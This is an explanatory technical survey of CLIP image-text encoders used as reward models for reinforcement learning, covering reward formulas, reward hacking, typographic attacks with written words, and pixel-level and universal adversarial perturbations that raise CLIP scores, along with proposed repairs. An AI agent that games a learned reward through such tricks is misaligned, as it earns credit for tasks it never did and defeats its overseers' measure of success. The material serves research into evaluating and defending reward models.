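# Adversarial and typographic weaknesses of CLIP encoders used as rewards

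## How does a CLIP encoder become a reward?

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, released by OpenAI in 2021, that together score how well an image matches a sentence. Researchers soon began to train agents on that score. Someone writes the task as a sentence, a camera films the agent, and the agent's reward is higher when CLIP rates the image a better match. This avoids programming a reward by hand, but the reward inherits CLIP's faults. A written word in the scene, a computed pixel change that is too small to notice, and a printed patch can each raise the score of an image that does not show what the sentence describes. Several formulas are in use for turning the score into a reward, and the choice of formula partly determines how much an agent could gain from these faults.

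Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, such as a simulated robot, repeatedly receives an observation of its surroundings and uses its policy, usually a neural network, to pick an action. After each action, a reward function returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these numbers over an episode. The reward is the algorithm's only information about the task. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. For "kneel down", someone has to write code that determines from joint positions whether a simulated body is kneeling, and a CLIP reward replaces that code.

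The two networks in CLIP are encoders. One turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, so that both land in one shared vector space. OpenAI described the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained the encoders on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Training takes a batch of $N$ such pairs and computes the cosine between every image and every text. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.) For image $i$ the loss is

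$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(I_i,T_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(I_i,T_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences. A matching term runs from each text to all the images. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the web page that announced the model, describes the exercise as picking out which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets really belonged to a given image.

Because training compares cosines within a batch, adding the same constant to all of them does not change the loss, and no particular value has to mean "a good match". In practice the cosines cluster well below 1. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the space. *CLIPScore* (2021), which used the cosine to measure caption quality, never observed a negative value and multiplied the scores by 2.5 to spread them out. On 22,000 images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward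 Modeling* (2026) found a median cosine of .303 with the real caption and .294 with a caption altered to be wrong. The two medians are close partly because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (word pieces) of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after that point.

### The cosine as a reward

The plainest way to build a reward from this comes from Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Write $s$ for the state of the simulated world, $\psi(s)$ for the image that the camera renders from it, and $l$ for the goal prompt, the sentence that states the task. The map $\psi$ is the observation function. The reward is the cosine between two embeddings:

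$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s)=\cos\big(\text{CLIP}_L(l),\ \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\big)$$

They used short prompts, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and kept the first wording they tried for every task. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, still gives this formula as the usual definition of a reward from a vision-language model.

During training, the software embeds the prompt once. As the agent acts, its experience goes into a buffer without rewards. At intervals, the image encoder processes a batch of stored frames to fill in the rewards. CLIP's weights never change, so the same image gets the same reward throughout training.

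A small example shows what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose embeddings had three coordinates instead of hundreds, and the goal prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" had the embedding $\mathbf g=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. The first coordinate loosely tracks "robot" and the second "kneeling". The third is large for every image and zero for every text, which crudely represents the gap between the image and text regions. An image of the robot kneeling has the embedding $(0.20,\,0.25,\,0.95)$. All these vectors have length 1 up to rounding, so the cosine is the sum of products, $0.6\times0.20+0.8\times0.25=0.32$. An image of the robot standing, $(0.30,\,0.10,\,0.95)$, gets 0.26.

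The standing robot thus receives about four fifths of the reward for kneeling. This high baseline is harmless in itself when episodes have a fixed length, because adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the ranking of policies. But the gap between the two scores is only 0.06, so anything that raises the standing robot's score by more than that gives the agent more reward than kneeling does.

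Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that such unearned credit arises because cosine scores respond more to shared wording than to outcomes, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" lie close together. They also argue that the scores reward unfinished tasks, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may score well for picking up the tool.

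### Goal-baseline regularization

Much of what an image embedding encodes has nothing to do with the task. The floor, the lighting and the colour of the robot all push it about. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore add a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). Let $\mathbf b$ be its embedding, $\mathbf g$ that of the goal prompt and $\mathbf s$ that of the image, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the straight line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$. The regularized reward is

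$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf s+(1-\alpha)\mathbf s-\mathbf g\big\|^2$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to read after splitting the distance into two parts at right angles to each other. If $\mathbf p$ is the point on the line nearest to $\mathbf s$, the reward equals

$$1-\tfrac12\|\mathbf p-\mathbf g\|^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\|\mathbf s-\mathbf p\|^2$$

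The first distance measures how far the image has moved from "a humanoid robot" toward "a humanoid robot kneeling". The second measures everything else about the image, and it shrinks as $\alpha$ increases. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is the plain cosine. The second distance drops out at $\alpha=1$, so only the position along the line counts.

The toy vectors show both the gain and a cost. Let $\mathbf b=(1,0,0)$, and let a third image, of a kneeling person and no robot, be at $(0,\,0.20,\,0.98)$.

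| Image | Cosine ($\alpha=0$) | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kneeling | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Robot standing | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Person kneeling, no robot | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The gap between the kneeling and the standing robot widens from 0.06 to 0.07, as intended. Under full projection, though, the image without a robot scores highest, because both prompts mention the robot and the subtraction cancels it. Since the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant, Rocamonde and colleagues tune $\alpha$, and they report that most intermediate values do better than either extreme. *DriveMind* (2025), another driving paper, raises the related objection that without a prompt describing what should not happen, the projected reward may favour ambiguous or unsafe states that partly match the target.

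*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses a different correction. It weights the cosine similarity with the goal at 0.7 and subtracts 0.3 times the similarity between the current image and the first image of the episode. The subtraction encourages the agent to leave its starting position, but it also rewards any visible change, useful or not.

### A contest between prompts

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, went back to the comparison that CLIP was trained on. Their agents worked in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone, each with a list of possible goals. For the current image $o$ and goal $l$ they compute

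$$p=\frac{\exp(\cos(o,l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\cos(o,l')/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the goal and a set of other goals. This operation, a softmax, turns the cosines into shares that add up to 1. The reward is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$ and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends as soon as the agent earns the 1. To keep the reward from fluctuating, Baumli and colleagues draw the rival goals at random from the task list once and hold them fixed throughout training.

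If the kneeling robot, whose cosine for "kneeling" is 0.32, scores 0.29 for "standing" and 0.27 for "sitting in the lotus position", the goal's share is 95% with $\tau=0.01$. The image of the kneeling person would also get 95% if its three cosines were 0.16, 0.13 and 0.11, because the share depends only on the differences between the cosines. The standing robot fares much worse than it did under the plain cosine. If it scores 0.26 for "kneeling" and 0.31 for "standing", the goal's share falls below 1%.

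The two forms of reward can therefore be exploited in different ways. The cosine reward rises with every small increase in similarity, at every step, and has no point at which the task counts as done. It rises even when a change makes the image slightly more similar to all the prompts at once. An equal increase across all the prompts doesn't raise the softmax reward, which depends on how much better the image matches the goal than its rivals. But the softmax shares always sum to one, and Baumli and colleagues draw the rivals from goals that are achievable in the environment, so there is no option for "none of these". An image that fits every prompt badly can still give the goal the largest share if it fits the goal least badly. The softmax also gives little protection against a fault that affects one prompt in particular, as a word written in the image may.

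The threshold is separate from the comparison with other prompts. It removes the reward for getting slightly closer, whether through real progress or by fooling the model, and any reason to push the score further once the agent has passed it. Other designs combine these parts differently. *MineDojo* (2022) trained agents in the game Minecraft on a CLIP-style model that scores the last 16 frames of the agent's own view. *RL-GPT* (2024) uses that model to compare the task prompt with 31 others but keeps the reward graded. It subtracts 1/32, the share expected by chance, and sets negative values to zero. *VLM-RL* (2024) pairs one description of good driving with one of bad driving. Huang and colleagues use a threshold without comparing prompts, give the reward only once, and reduce it for instructions that the model classifies as fulfilled too often.

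### Reward hacking and the uninformative reward

An agent can fail under a CLIP reward in two ways. In reward hacking, the agent scores high on the computed reward but fails the intended task. If the reward is uninformative, meaning too flat or too noisy to learn from, the agent neither completes the task nor scores high.

The theoretical literature makes a similar distinction. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. A constant reward is useless, but it can never be hacked in this sense. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the computed reward must correlate with the true one under some ordinary base policy, and optimizing it must leave the agent with less true reward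 than the base policy earned. This excludes rewards that were never related to the goal, but it can also miss cases where a CLIP reward is hacked. A humanoid with an untrained policy almost never kneels, so one trained to kneel can hardly do worse, even if it has found a way to score high while standing. The looser definition covers that case.

Uninformative CLIP rewards are common. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP reward against the car's position in MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must get up a hill. With the default cartoon graphics, the reward peaked roughly where it should, but the curve leading up to the peak was so badly shaped that they expected an agent to have trouble learning from it. Zhang and colleagues attributed another case to low image resolution. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, the peg is about 7 pixels long in the image CLIP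 receives, and fits inside one of the patches into which the encoder divides the image. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) plots the scores of three pretrained models over episodes in which an expert performed the task correctly, and the scores fluctuated instead of rising.

When the success rate is low, the computed reward is also needed to tell which of the two has happened. It is high in the case of hacking and low or without a clear trend in the other case. A high success rate can also mislead. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the episode normally ends when the pole drops. Under that rule any positive reward, even a constant one, would teach the agent to balance, so Rocamonde and colleagues removed the rule.

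Huang and colleagues call a reward a false positive when it is given to behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. A false positive is an error in the reward function, and it becomes reward hacking only when a policy produces the behaviour and receives the reward.

In all these formulas, information about the world comes only from an image or a sequence of images, so two states that look the same on camera earn the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. The policy may have access to more information than the reward model. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores a video of the whole episode against the task description, while the policy reads the exact state of the simulator. The camera's position also matters. Rocamonde and colleagues fixed theirs in place because the original one moved with the humanoid and could make some tasks impossible to judge. The Minecraft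 agent's camera moves with it, so the agent can change the image the reward model receives by turning around as well as by doing what the prompt describes.

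## Why does a written word override what the picture shows?

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the network was learning to read. His colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) named this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, because text placed in the image makes the model respond to the word instead of the object. The attacker needs no access to the network and no computation, since a photograph of handwriting is often enough.

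OpenAI's researchers began their explanation with single neurons, looking for the images that most strongly activated each one in a version of CLIP called RN50x4, a convolutional network. One neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to both piggy banks and a row of three dollar signs. Gizmodo reported that CLIP identifies a piggy bank by combining "finance" with "dolls, toys", so drawing dollar signs over a picture of a standard poodle was enough to make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Since the dollar signs worked without spelling "piggy bank", an agent would not need to show the camera the exact words of its goal prompt. Writing that CLIP associates with those words can work too.

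Goh and colleagues confirmed that the attacks work both in zero-shot classification, where CLIP compares the image with written labels, and against a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the image features alone. The probe uses no label text, so the word must change the image embedding itself, which every CLIP reward starts from. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) later showed RN50x4 photographs of an object next to a sticky note with a handwritten word, and asked it to choose between the object and the word. It chose the object in 98% of the photographs when the word was blanked out, and in 33% when the word was visible.

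### Captions that repeat the text in the image

CLIP's training loss doesn't depend on how the network matches an image to its caption. If the image is a book cover and the caption is the book's title, the network can match them just by reading the title.

Web captions often repeat words that appear in their images. For *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on the nearly two billion image-caption pairs of LAION-2B, a public web collection used to train many open CLIP models. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and about 60% of the captions for those images repeated at least one word of that text exactly. Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when near matches were counted to allow for recognition errors.

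To test whether these captions cause the problem, Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on sets of 3 million image-caption pairs and measured their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. A model trained on a random sample reached 20.4%. Training only on images without text gave 22.8%, and training only on images with text gave 7.1%. When every training image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the random sample's result. When every word of the caption appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2%. So lettering alone does little harm, but captions that the network can match by reading keep it from learning to recognize objects.

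The filtering of LAION-2B probably made the problem worse. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to score each image-caption pair and dropped those with a cosine similarity below 0.28. A caption that repeats the text in its image scores higher, so it is more likely to pass the filter and end up in the training data of later models. A comparison by Westerhoff and colleagues supports this. Among ViT-B-16 encoders from one team, the one trained on an unfiltered web collection chose the object over the handwritten word 88.7% of the time, while the one trained on a subset selected by CLIP score did so 71.2% of the time. With the words blanked out, both chose the object about 98% of the time.

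The explanation is an inference for OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI has not released their training pairs. It is plausible, since those pairs also came from the web.

### How the word reaches the embedding

Most current CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each as a vector called a token. They add one extra token, the summary token ("cls" in papers), which doesn't represent any patch. In every layer, attention heads pass information between tokens, and each head computes weights that set how much a token receives from each of the others. After the last layer, the summary token becomes the image embedding. A CLIP reward doesn't use the final patch tokens, so a written word can change the reward only if some attention head moves information about it into the summary token.

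In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for those heads. They overlaid ImageNet photographs with the name of a wrong class and trained two linear probes on the summary token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word stayed low in the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half and ended above 99% in every encoder they tested. The final summary token thus contains information about both the object and the word.

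They then scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text. For this they took 10,000 photographs with little text in them and added a line of text along the bottom, so that they knew which patches contained it. If $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that the summary token gives to patch $t$ in head $h$ for image $x$, the score is

$$T_h=\sum_x \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{h,t}(x)}$$

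where the lower sum runs over all patches. Most heads showed no preference. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began its steep climb only after the layers that contain them.

A high score shows only where a head takes its input from, so the method also tests how each head affects accuracy. It goes down the ranking and switches off one head at a time by setting its contribution to the summary token to zero. A head stays off if accuracy on the attacked images improves. The search ends when accuracy on clean images would drop by a percentage point, or when too many heads in a row have brought no improvement. This left 8 of 144 heads switched off in the small ViT-B, 24 of 384 in ViT-H and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG. In a separate check, Hufe and colleagues left the heads on and varied how much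 attention went to the patches. The attacks worked better as that attention increased.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that a head can give a text patch a lot of weight and still pass on something other than the text, so their method examines the heads' outputs. For each head in the last fifth of the network, they train a sparse dictionary, a small network that rewrites the head's output as a combination of a few features from a long list. They then compute two scores.

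The first, the Clarity Score, is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that most activate a feature. For a feature that responds to Siamese cats, these images resemble one another, so the score is high. A text feature responds to product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common apart from lettering, so its score is low. The second score uses gradients to measure how strongly the text patches drive a feature. Although the two scores are measured quite differently, they pick out largely the same heads in the late layers. The Clarity Score needs no labels or images with added text, whereas Dyslexify needs labelled images for its search.

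Liu and colleagues also found that these heads respond more to the look of writing than to legible words. When they replaced the real words with scrambled letter shapes, the second score ranked the heads in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.98 for ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for ViT-H/14). So changing a text's wording or typeface should not defeat a defence that switches these heads off.

The weakness is more sharply confined to these heads in some encoders than in others. As a control, Liu and colleagues switched off twenty random sets of late heads in each encoder, each set the same size as the one chosen by the Clarity Score. In ViT-H/14, switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 23.3 points, compared with 7.9 for the average random set and 16.5 for the best. In ViT-bigG/14, the chosen heads gained 12.8 points and the best random set 12.6, although the average random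 set lost 3.7 and hurt performance on clean images far more than the chosen heads did. The dictionaries may not be essential, since a direct gradient measure ranked the heads about as well without one, though it needs images with added text.

### How often a handwritten note wins

SCAM is the largest set of real photographs for testing this weakness. Nine people photographed 1,162 scenes with their own phones, indoors and outdoors. Each scene shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. Westerhoff and colleagues made two more versions of every photograph, one with the word painted over in the colour of the note and one with the same word put back in a computer font, so any difference in accuracy between the versions comes from the writing.

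The test has two labels, the object and the written word. Each label's embedding is the average over 32 template sentences that contain it, such as "a photo of a clock". The encoder's answer is the label whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the image embedding. Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the handwritten word was visible, and by 36 with the computer font. The table gives the accuracy in percent for five encoders. Researchers have used ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 as reward models.

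| Encoder | Training data | Word removed | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | OpenAI's own | 99.14 | 40.14 | 26.61 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 99.05 | 62.53 | 48.23 |
| CLIP ViT-H-14 | LAION-2B | 99.22 | 62.96 | 47.63 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG-14 | LAION-2B | 99.40 | 70.89 | 58.91 |
| SigLIP ViT-L-16-256 | WebLI | 99.57 | 86.48 | 80.10 |

SigLIP is a relative of CLIP that trains with a different loss. It looks far safer than the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, but the two also differ in training data and patch size. Westerhoff and colleagues made a closer comparison, using CLIP and SigLIP encoders trained on the same multilingual data. SigLIP's accuracy was only 7 points higher on average (75.8% to 69.0%), and nearly all of that lead came from the larger pair of encoders. In the smaller pair, the accuracies were 77.7% and 76.7%. The loss may help, but most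 of the 24-point gap between the two rows of the table probably has other causes.

Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between an encoder's number of parameters and its accuracy under attack, though smaller patches tended to go with more errors. Some encoders lost no accuracy when the word was added. A ViT-B-32 trained on a medium-sized unfiltered web collection scored 88% without the word and 90% with it, apparently because it had learned too little to read. It was also worse at recognizing the objects.

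### From a lost classification to a higher reward

A reward involves a different comparison. Write $x$ for an image without the writing and $x'$ for the same scene with it. In the SCAM test, the attack succeeds if $x'$ has a higher cosine with the word than with the object. A plain CLIP reward has a single goal prompt $g$, and the writing earns the agent

$$\cos(x',g)-\cos(x,g)$$

This gain matters if it is large compared with the reward the agent would get for doing the task. Classification accuracy does not measure its size, because a written word can change the classification by a tiny margin, or by lowering the image's cosine similarity with the object's label. In the picture that Westerhoff and colleagues use to explain their test, a clock next to the word "taxi" is classified as 87.6% taxi and 12.4% clock. If those percentages come from a softmax with the usual temperature of 0.01,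 the cosine similarity for "taxi" is only 0.02 higher than for "clock".

The two measures can even rank encoders in opposite orders. Lin and colleagues rendered single words on plain backgrounds and computed the cosine between each image and its own word. OpenAI's ViT-B-32 averaged 0.317 and the LAION-2B version 0.368, so by this measure the LAION encoder responds more strongly to text. Yet it is also more robust on SCAM, with 74.7% accuracy against 60.8%. Cosines from different encoders are not strictly comparable, but the reversal is enough reason not to choose a reward model by SCAM accuracy alone.

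The plain-background figure also shows that a one-word goal prompt is vulnerable to written text. In the same OpenAI encoder, web photographs without any text had an average cosine similarity of 0.322 with their real captions, after LAION's filter had removed the worst-matching photographs. An image containing only a word therefore matches that word about as well as an ordinary photograph matches its caption. If the goal prompt were just "kneeling", a card with "kneeling" on it might score as high as a robot that kneels.

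With a full sentence, one written word covers only part of the prompt. Lin and colleagues tested a similar case by erasing from images the words that also occurred in their captions. The average cosine similarity fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they erased patches of the same kind at random places. The matching words therefore added about 0.035, which is about four times the gap between true and altered captions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, though that gap was measured on other images. The effect varied a lot between images, and some scored higher once the text was gone because it had nothing to do with the caption.

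The toy vectors from the previous section, whose first two coordinates track "robot" and "kneeling", show the effect of prompt length. Let the one-word prompt "kneeling" be $(0,\,1,\,0)$ and the full sentence be $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. Suppose the robot stands in front of a wall with "kneeling" written on it, and the writing moves the image embedding from $(0.30,\,0.10,\,0.95)$ to $(0.29,\,0.18,\,0.94)$. The last column gives the goal-baseline reward for the full sentence with full projection.

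| Image | "kneeling" | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Full sentence, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot standing | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Robot standing, word on the wall | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Robot kneeling | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, writing the word on the wall adds 0.08 to the reward under the one-word prompt and 0.06 under the full-sentence prompt. Kneeling adds 0.15 and 0.06. The writing therefore adds about half as much reward as kneeling under the one-word prompt, but about the same amount under the full sentence. This is because a kneeling robot here looks less like a robot, which lowers its reward under the full sentence, while writing on the wall leaves the robot in full view. Other numbers would give a different result, but the example shows that a longer prompt is not automatically safer, because it can reduce the reward for the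 task just as much as it reduces the effect of the word.

A SCAM-style test would miss this problem. The image with the writing has a cosine of 0.29 with the label "robot" and 0.18 with "kneeling", so the encoder classifies it as a robot and passes, even though the standing robot gets the reward for kneeling.

Goal-baseline regularization reduces the gain in this example but doesn't remove it, because the word pushes the embedding in the direction from baseline to goal. Comparing the goal prompt with a rival prompt protects even less. If the standing robot's cosine with the rival prompt "standing" stays at 0.31 while its cosine with the goal rises from 0.26 to 0.32, the goal's share rises from under 1% to about 73%.

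A written word can override the picture only if the camera can see it. A simulated humanoid on a bare floor cannot write, but a robot in a kitchen or an office may have text in view.

### Repairs

The word reaches the embedding through a small number of attention heads, so one repair is to switch those heads off. Dyslexify does this permanently, without retraining. Liu and colleagues instead blocked their chosen heads from attending to the image patches. They also built a gated version that mutes a head only when its output for an image is unusually strong.

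Defense-Prefix, an older method, learns an extra token that goes before the class name in the prompt and does not change the image encoder. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on five encoders trained on LAION-2B, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The table gives average accuracies in percent for clean ImageNet photographs and three kinds of attacked image. RTA-100 and Disentangling are older test sets, made up largely or entirely of photographs with sticky notes. The last column uses ImageNet photographs into which an image editor inserted objects such as neon signs and billboards.

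| Repair | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| The same, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

The gains are real and the losses on clean images are small on average, but the ungated Clarity Score version lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points on ViT-bigG/14, a case that matters for rewards. Gating reduced that loss to 0.4 points. The figures for Disentangling are based on fewer than 200 images and vary a lot between encoders.

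Switching off heads also reduces the encoder's ability to read, which clean accuracy on object photographs does not measure. Hufe and colleagues tested this by having the encoders match pictures of words to a short list of candidates. ViT-H's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 51.3%, and ViT-bigG's fell from 74.8% to 54.5%. This loss could make the reward less informative for an agent that operates a phone, because its goals often depend on text on the screen. The repair is also partial, since ViT-bigG can still read more than half of the words.

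Hufe and colleagues got better results with a cruder method, running a text detector over each image and blurring whatever it found. This raised ViT-H's accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs from 54.1% to 80.0%, compared with 75.3% for Dyslexify, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points in all five encoders. The drawback is that the detector has to process every image, which for a reward means every frame the agent is scored on.

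Lin and colleagues trained a new CLIP model on about 107 million well-matched image-caption pairs from LAION, after removing every image in which their software detected text. The new model's average cosine similarity between an image of a word and the same word as text was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's model. It was also less accurate, scoring 52.6% on ImageNet against 63.3% for OpenAI's model, and averaging 44.3% against 52.5% over 38 test sets. Some of this loss may be due to the smaller training set, since OpenAI used about four times as many pairs.

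Two other approaches try to separate the written part of the embedding from the visual part. One learns a matrix that projects the embedding into a space where text has less influence. The other embeds each image and its mirror image, then compares the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate. Mirroring makes writing hard to read but leaves most objects recognizable, so the comparison helps identify the coordinates that carry text, which a filter can then suppress.

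All the accuracies above were measured on fixed sets of images that nobody adapted to the repair. For a reward, this is the main gap in the evidence, because a policy in training keeps changing what the camera sees in whatever way raises the score. Hufe and colleagues agree that defences should be tested against attacks designed to get around them, but call such a test "not feasible" here because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so one cannot compute a gradient for changing a word. That rules out gradient-based attacks, but an attacker can still try many words, sizes and positions and keep what scores best, and reinforcement learning works in much the same way. An image generator trained on a vision-language reward has learned to write words into its pictures.

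Liu and colleagues are more explicit about the limits of their method. They describe it as a static defence against a static family of attacks and list strongly warped text, handwriting and very low contrast as plausible ways around it. The design of their gated version creates another weakness. It acts only when a head's output exceeds a set threshold, so writing that keeps every head below the threshold would not trigger the defence.

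## How small a change to an image can raise its CLIP score?

A CLIP score can be raised by changes to an image that few people would notice. These changes are called adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to pixel values computed to change a model's output. A perturbation that shifts each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 can give an unrelated photograph a cosine similarity above 0.4 with a chosen prompt, whereas a photograph that matches its prompt usually scores about 0.3.

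Let $x$ be the image with its pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\mathbf g$ the embedding of the goal prompt. The perturbation $\delta$ is the solution of

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(\text{CLIP}_I(x+\delta),\,\mathbf g\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel value } i$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ is usually written as a fraction of 255, so a bound of 4 steps is $\varepsilon=4/255$. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations within 2/255 as completely imperceptible and says that a user could notice one of 4/255 by paying close attention.

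Raising an image's CLIP score is a targeted attack, because it pushes the image toward a chosen text. Many published success rates come from untargeted attacks, which succeed if the encoder gives any wrong answer. These rates show that an encoder is fragile, but an agent benefits only from errors that favour its goal prompt.

### Many tiny changes add up

The smaller CLIP encoders take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. For each number $i$ there is a gradient $G_i$, the rate at which the cosine changes as that number changes. As long as the changes are small, their effects add:

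$$\cos\big(\text{CLIP}_I(x+\delta),\mathbf g\big)\approx\cos\big(\text{CLIP}_I(x),\mathbf g\big)+\sum_i G_i\,\delta_i$$

The sum is largest when every pixel value moves by the full bound, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The gain is then $\varepsilon\sum_i|G_i|$, the bound times the sum of the absolute gradients.

Suppose the absolute gradients average 0.0001, a figure chosen for illustration. Moving one pixel value by 4/255 then adds less than 0.000002 to the cosine. Moving all of them adds

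$$150{,}528\times0.0001\times\tfrac{4}{255}\approx0.24$$

A gain of 0.24 is large on CLIP's scale. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) scored ten famous paintings against all ten titles. Each painting had a cosine similarity of 0.27 to 0.33 with its own title and 0.03 to 0.20 with the other nine. Adding 0.24 would raise a painting's score with a wrong title from 0.10 to 0.34, which is higher than every correct match.

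Random noise of the same strength, such as ordinary camera grain, barely changes the score. Its changes match the signs of the gradients only by chance, so most of them cancel, and the net effect is typically $\varepsilon\times0.0001\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0006. A perturbation works only if most of its 150,528 signs are right, which requires control over individual pixel values. A robot moving in front of a camera may not have the control that someone editing an image file has.

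The formula holds only for small changes, because the gradients change as the image does. Attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradients after each one. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, ran a 20-step attack on the original CLIP ViT-B/32, using photographs as the starting images and names of unrelated objects as the targets. With a bound of 4/255, the average cosine with the target reached 0.43. If the photographs started in the range of the mismatched paintings, they gained at least 0.23, which is close to the worked example. Larger bounds raised the average much less than the formula predicts, to 0.48 at 16/255 and 0.49 at 64/255. In a separate test, a 100-step attack reached 0.57 and 0.63 at those two bounds.

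Yang and Zhou also checked whether another model could detect the target in the attacked images. They used a ResNet-50, a classifier trained on labelled photographs without any text encoder. The target was among its top five predictions for 1 image in 300 at 4/255 and 4 in 300 at 64/255. The rank correlation between the rise in CLIP score and the evidence of the target was between −0.04 and 0, so a higher CLIP score for an attacked image was no sign that the described object was there.

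### One perturbation for many images and encoders

The attack above needs the encoder's weights and a new calculation for every image. An agent's camera produces a new frame at every step, so a perturbation made for one frame might not work on the next. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is a single pattern that raises the average score when added to many images.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for universal perturbations that would also work on encoders not used in the search. They optimized each pattern against a pool of up to 64 public CLIP encoders. At each step they used only some of the pool, favoring encoders that the current pattern fooled least. They then tested the patterns, bounded at 12/255, on nine encoders outside the pool, including five of OpenAI's, a SigLIP model and a ViT-bigG/14.

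The untargeted pattern removed an average of 75.6% of the nine encoders' accuracy across eight image collections. A pattern optimized against a single encoder removed 48.4%, while one optimized using a pool of 16 removed 69.2%. The best earlier method in the comparison removed 51.6%.

For the targeted version, they used ten sentences, such as "a great white shark flying over a bridge". They added the target sentence to each collection's list of class names and counted a success when the perturbed image matched that sentence better than any class name. The success rate averaged 80.4%, with 100% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, 57.2% on ImageNet and 54.5% on a collection of car models. This test resembles the reward that compares a goal prompt with rival prompts, so that reward is also vulnerable to universal perturbations.

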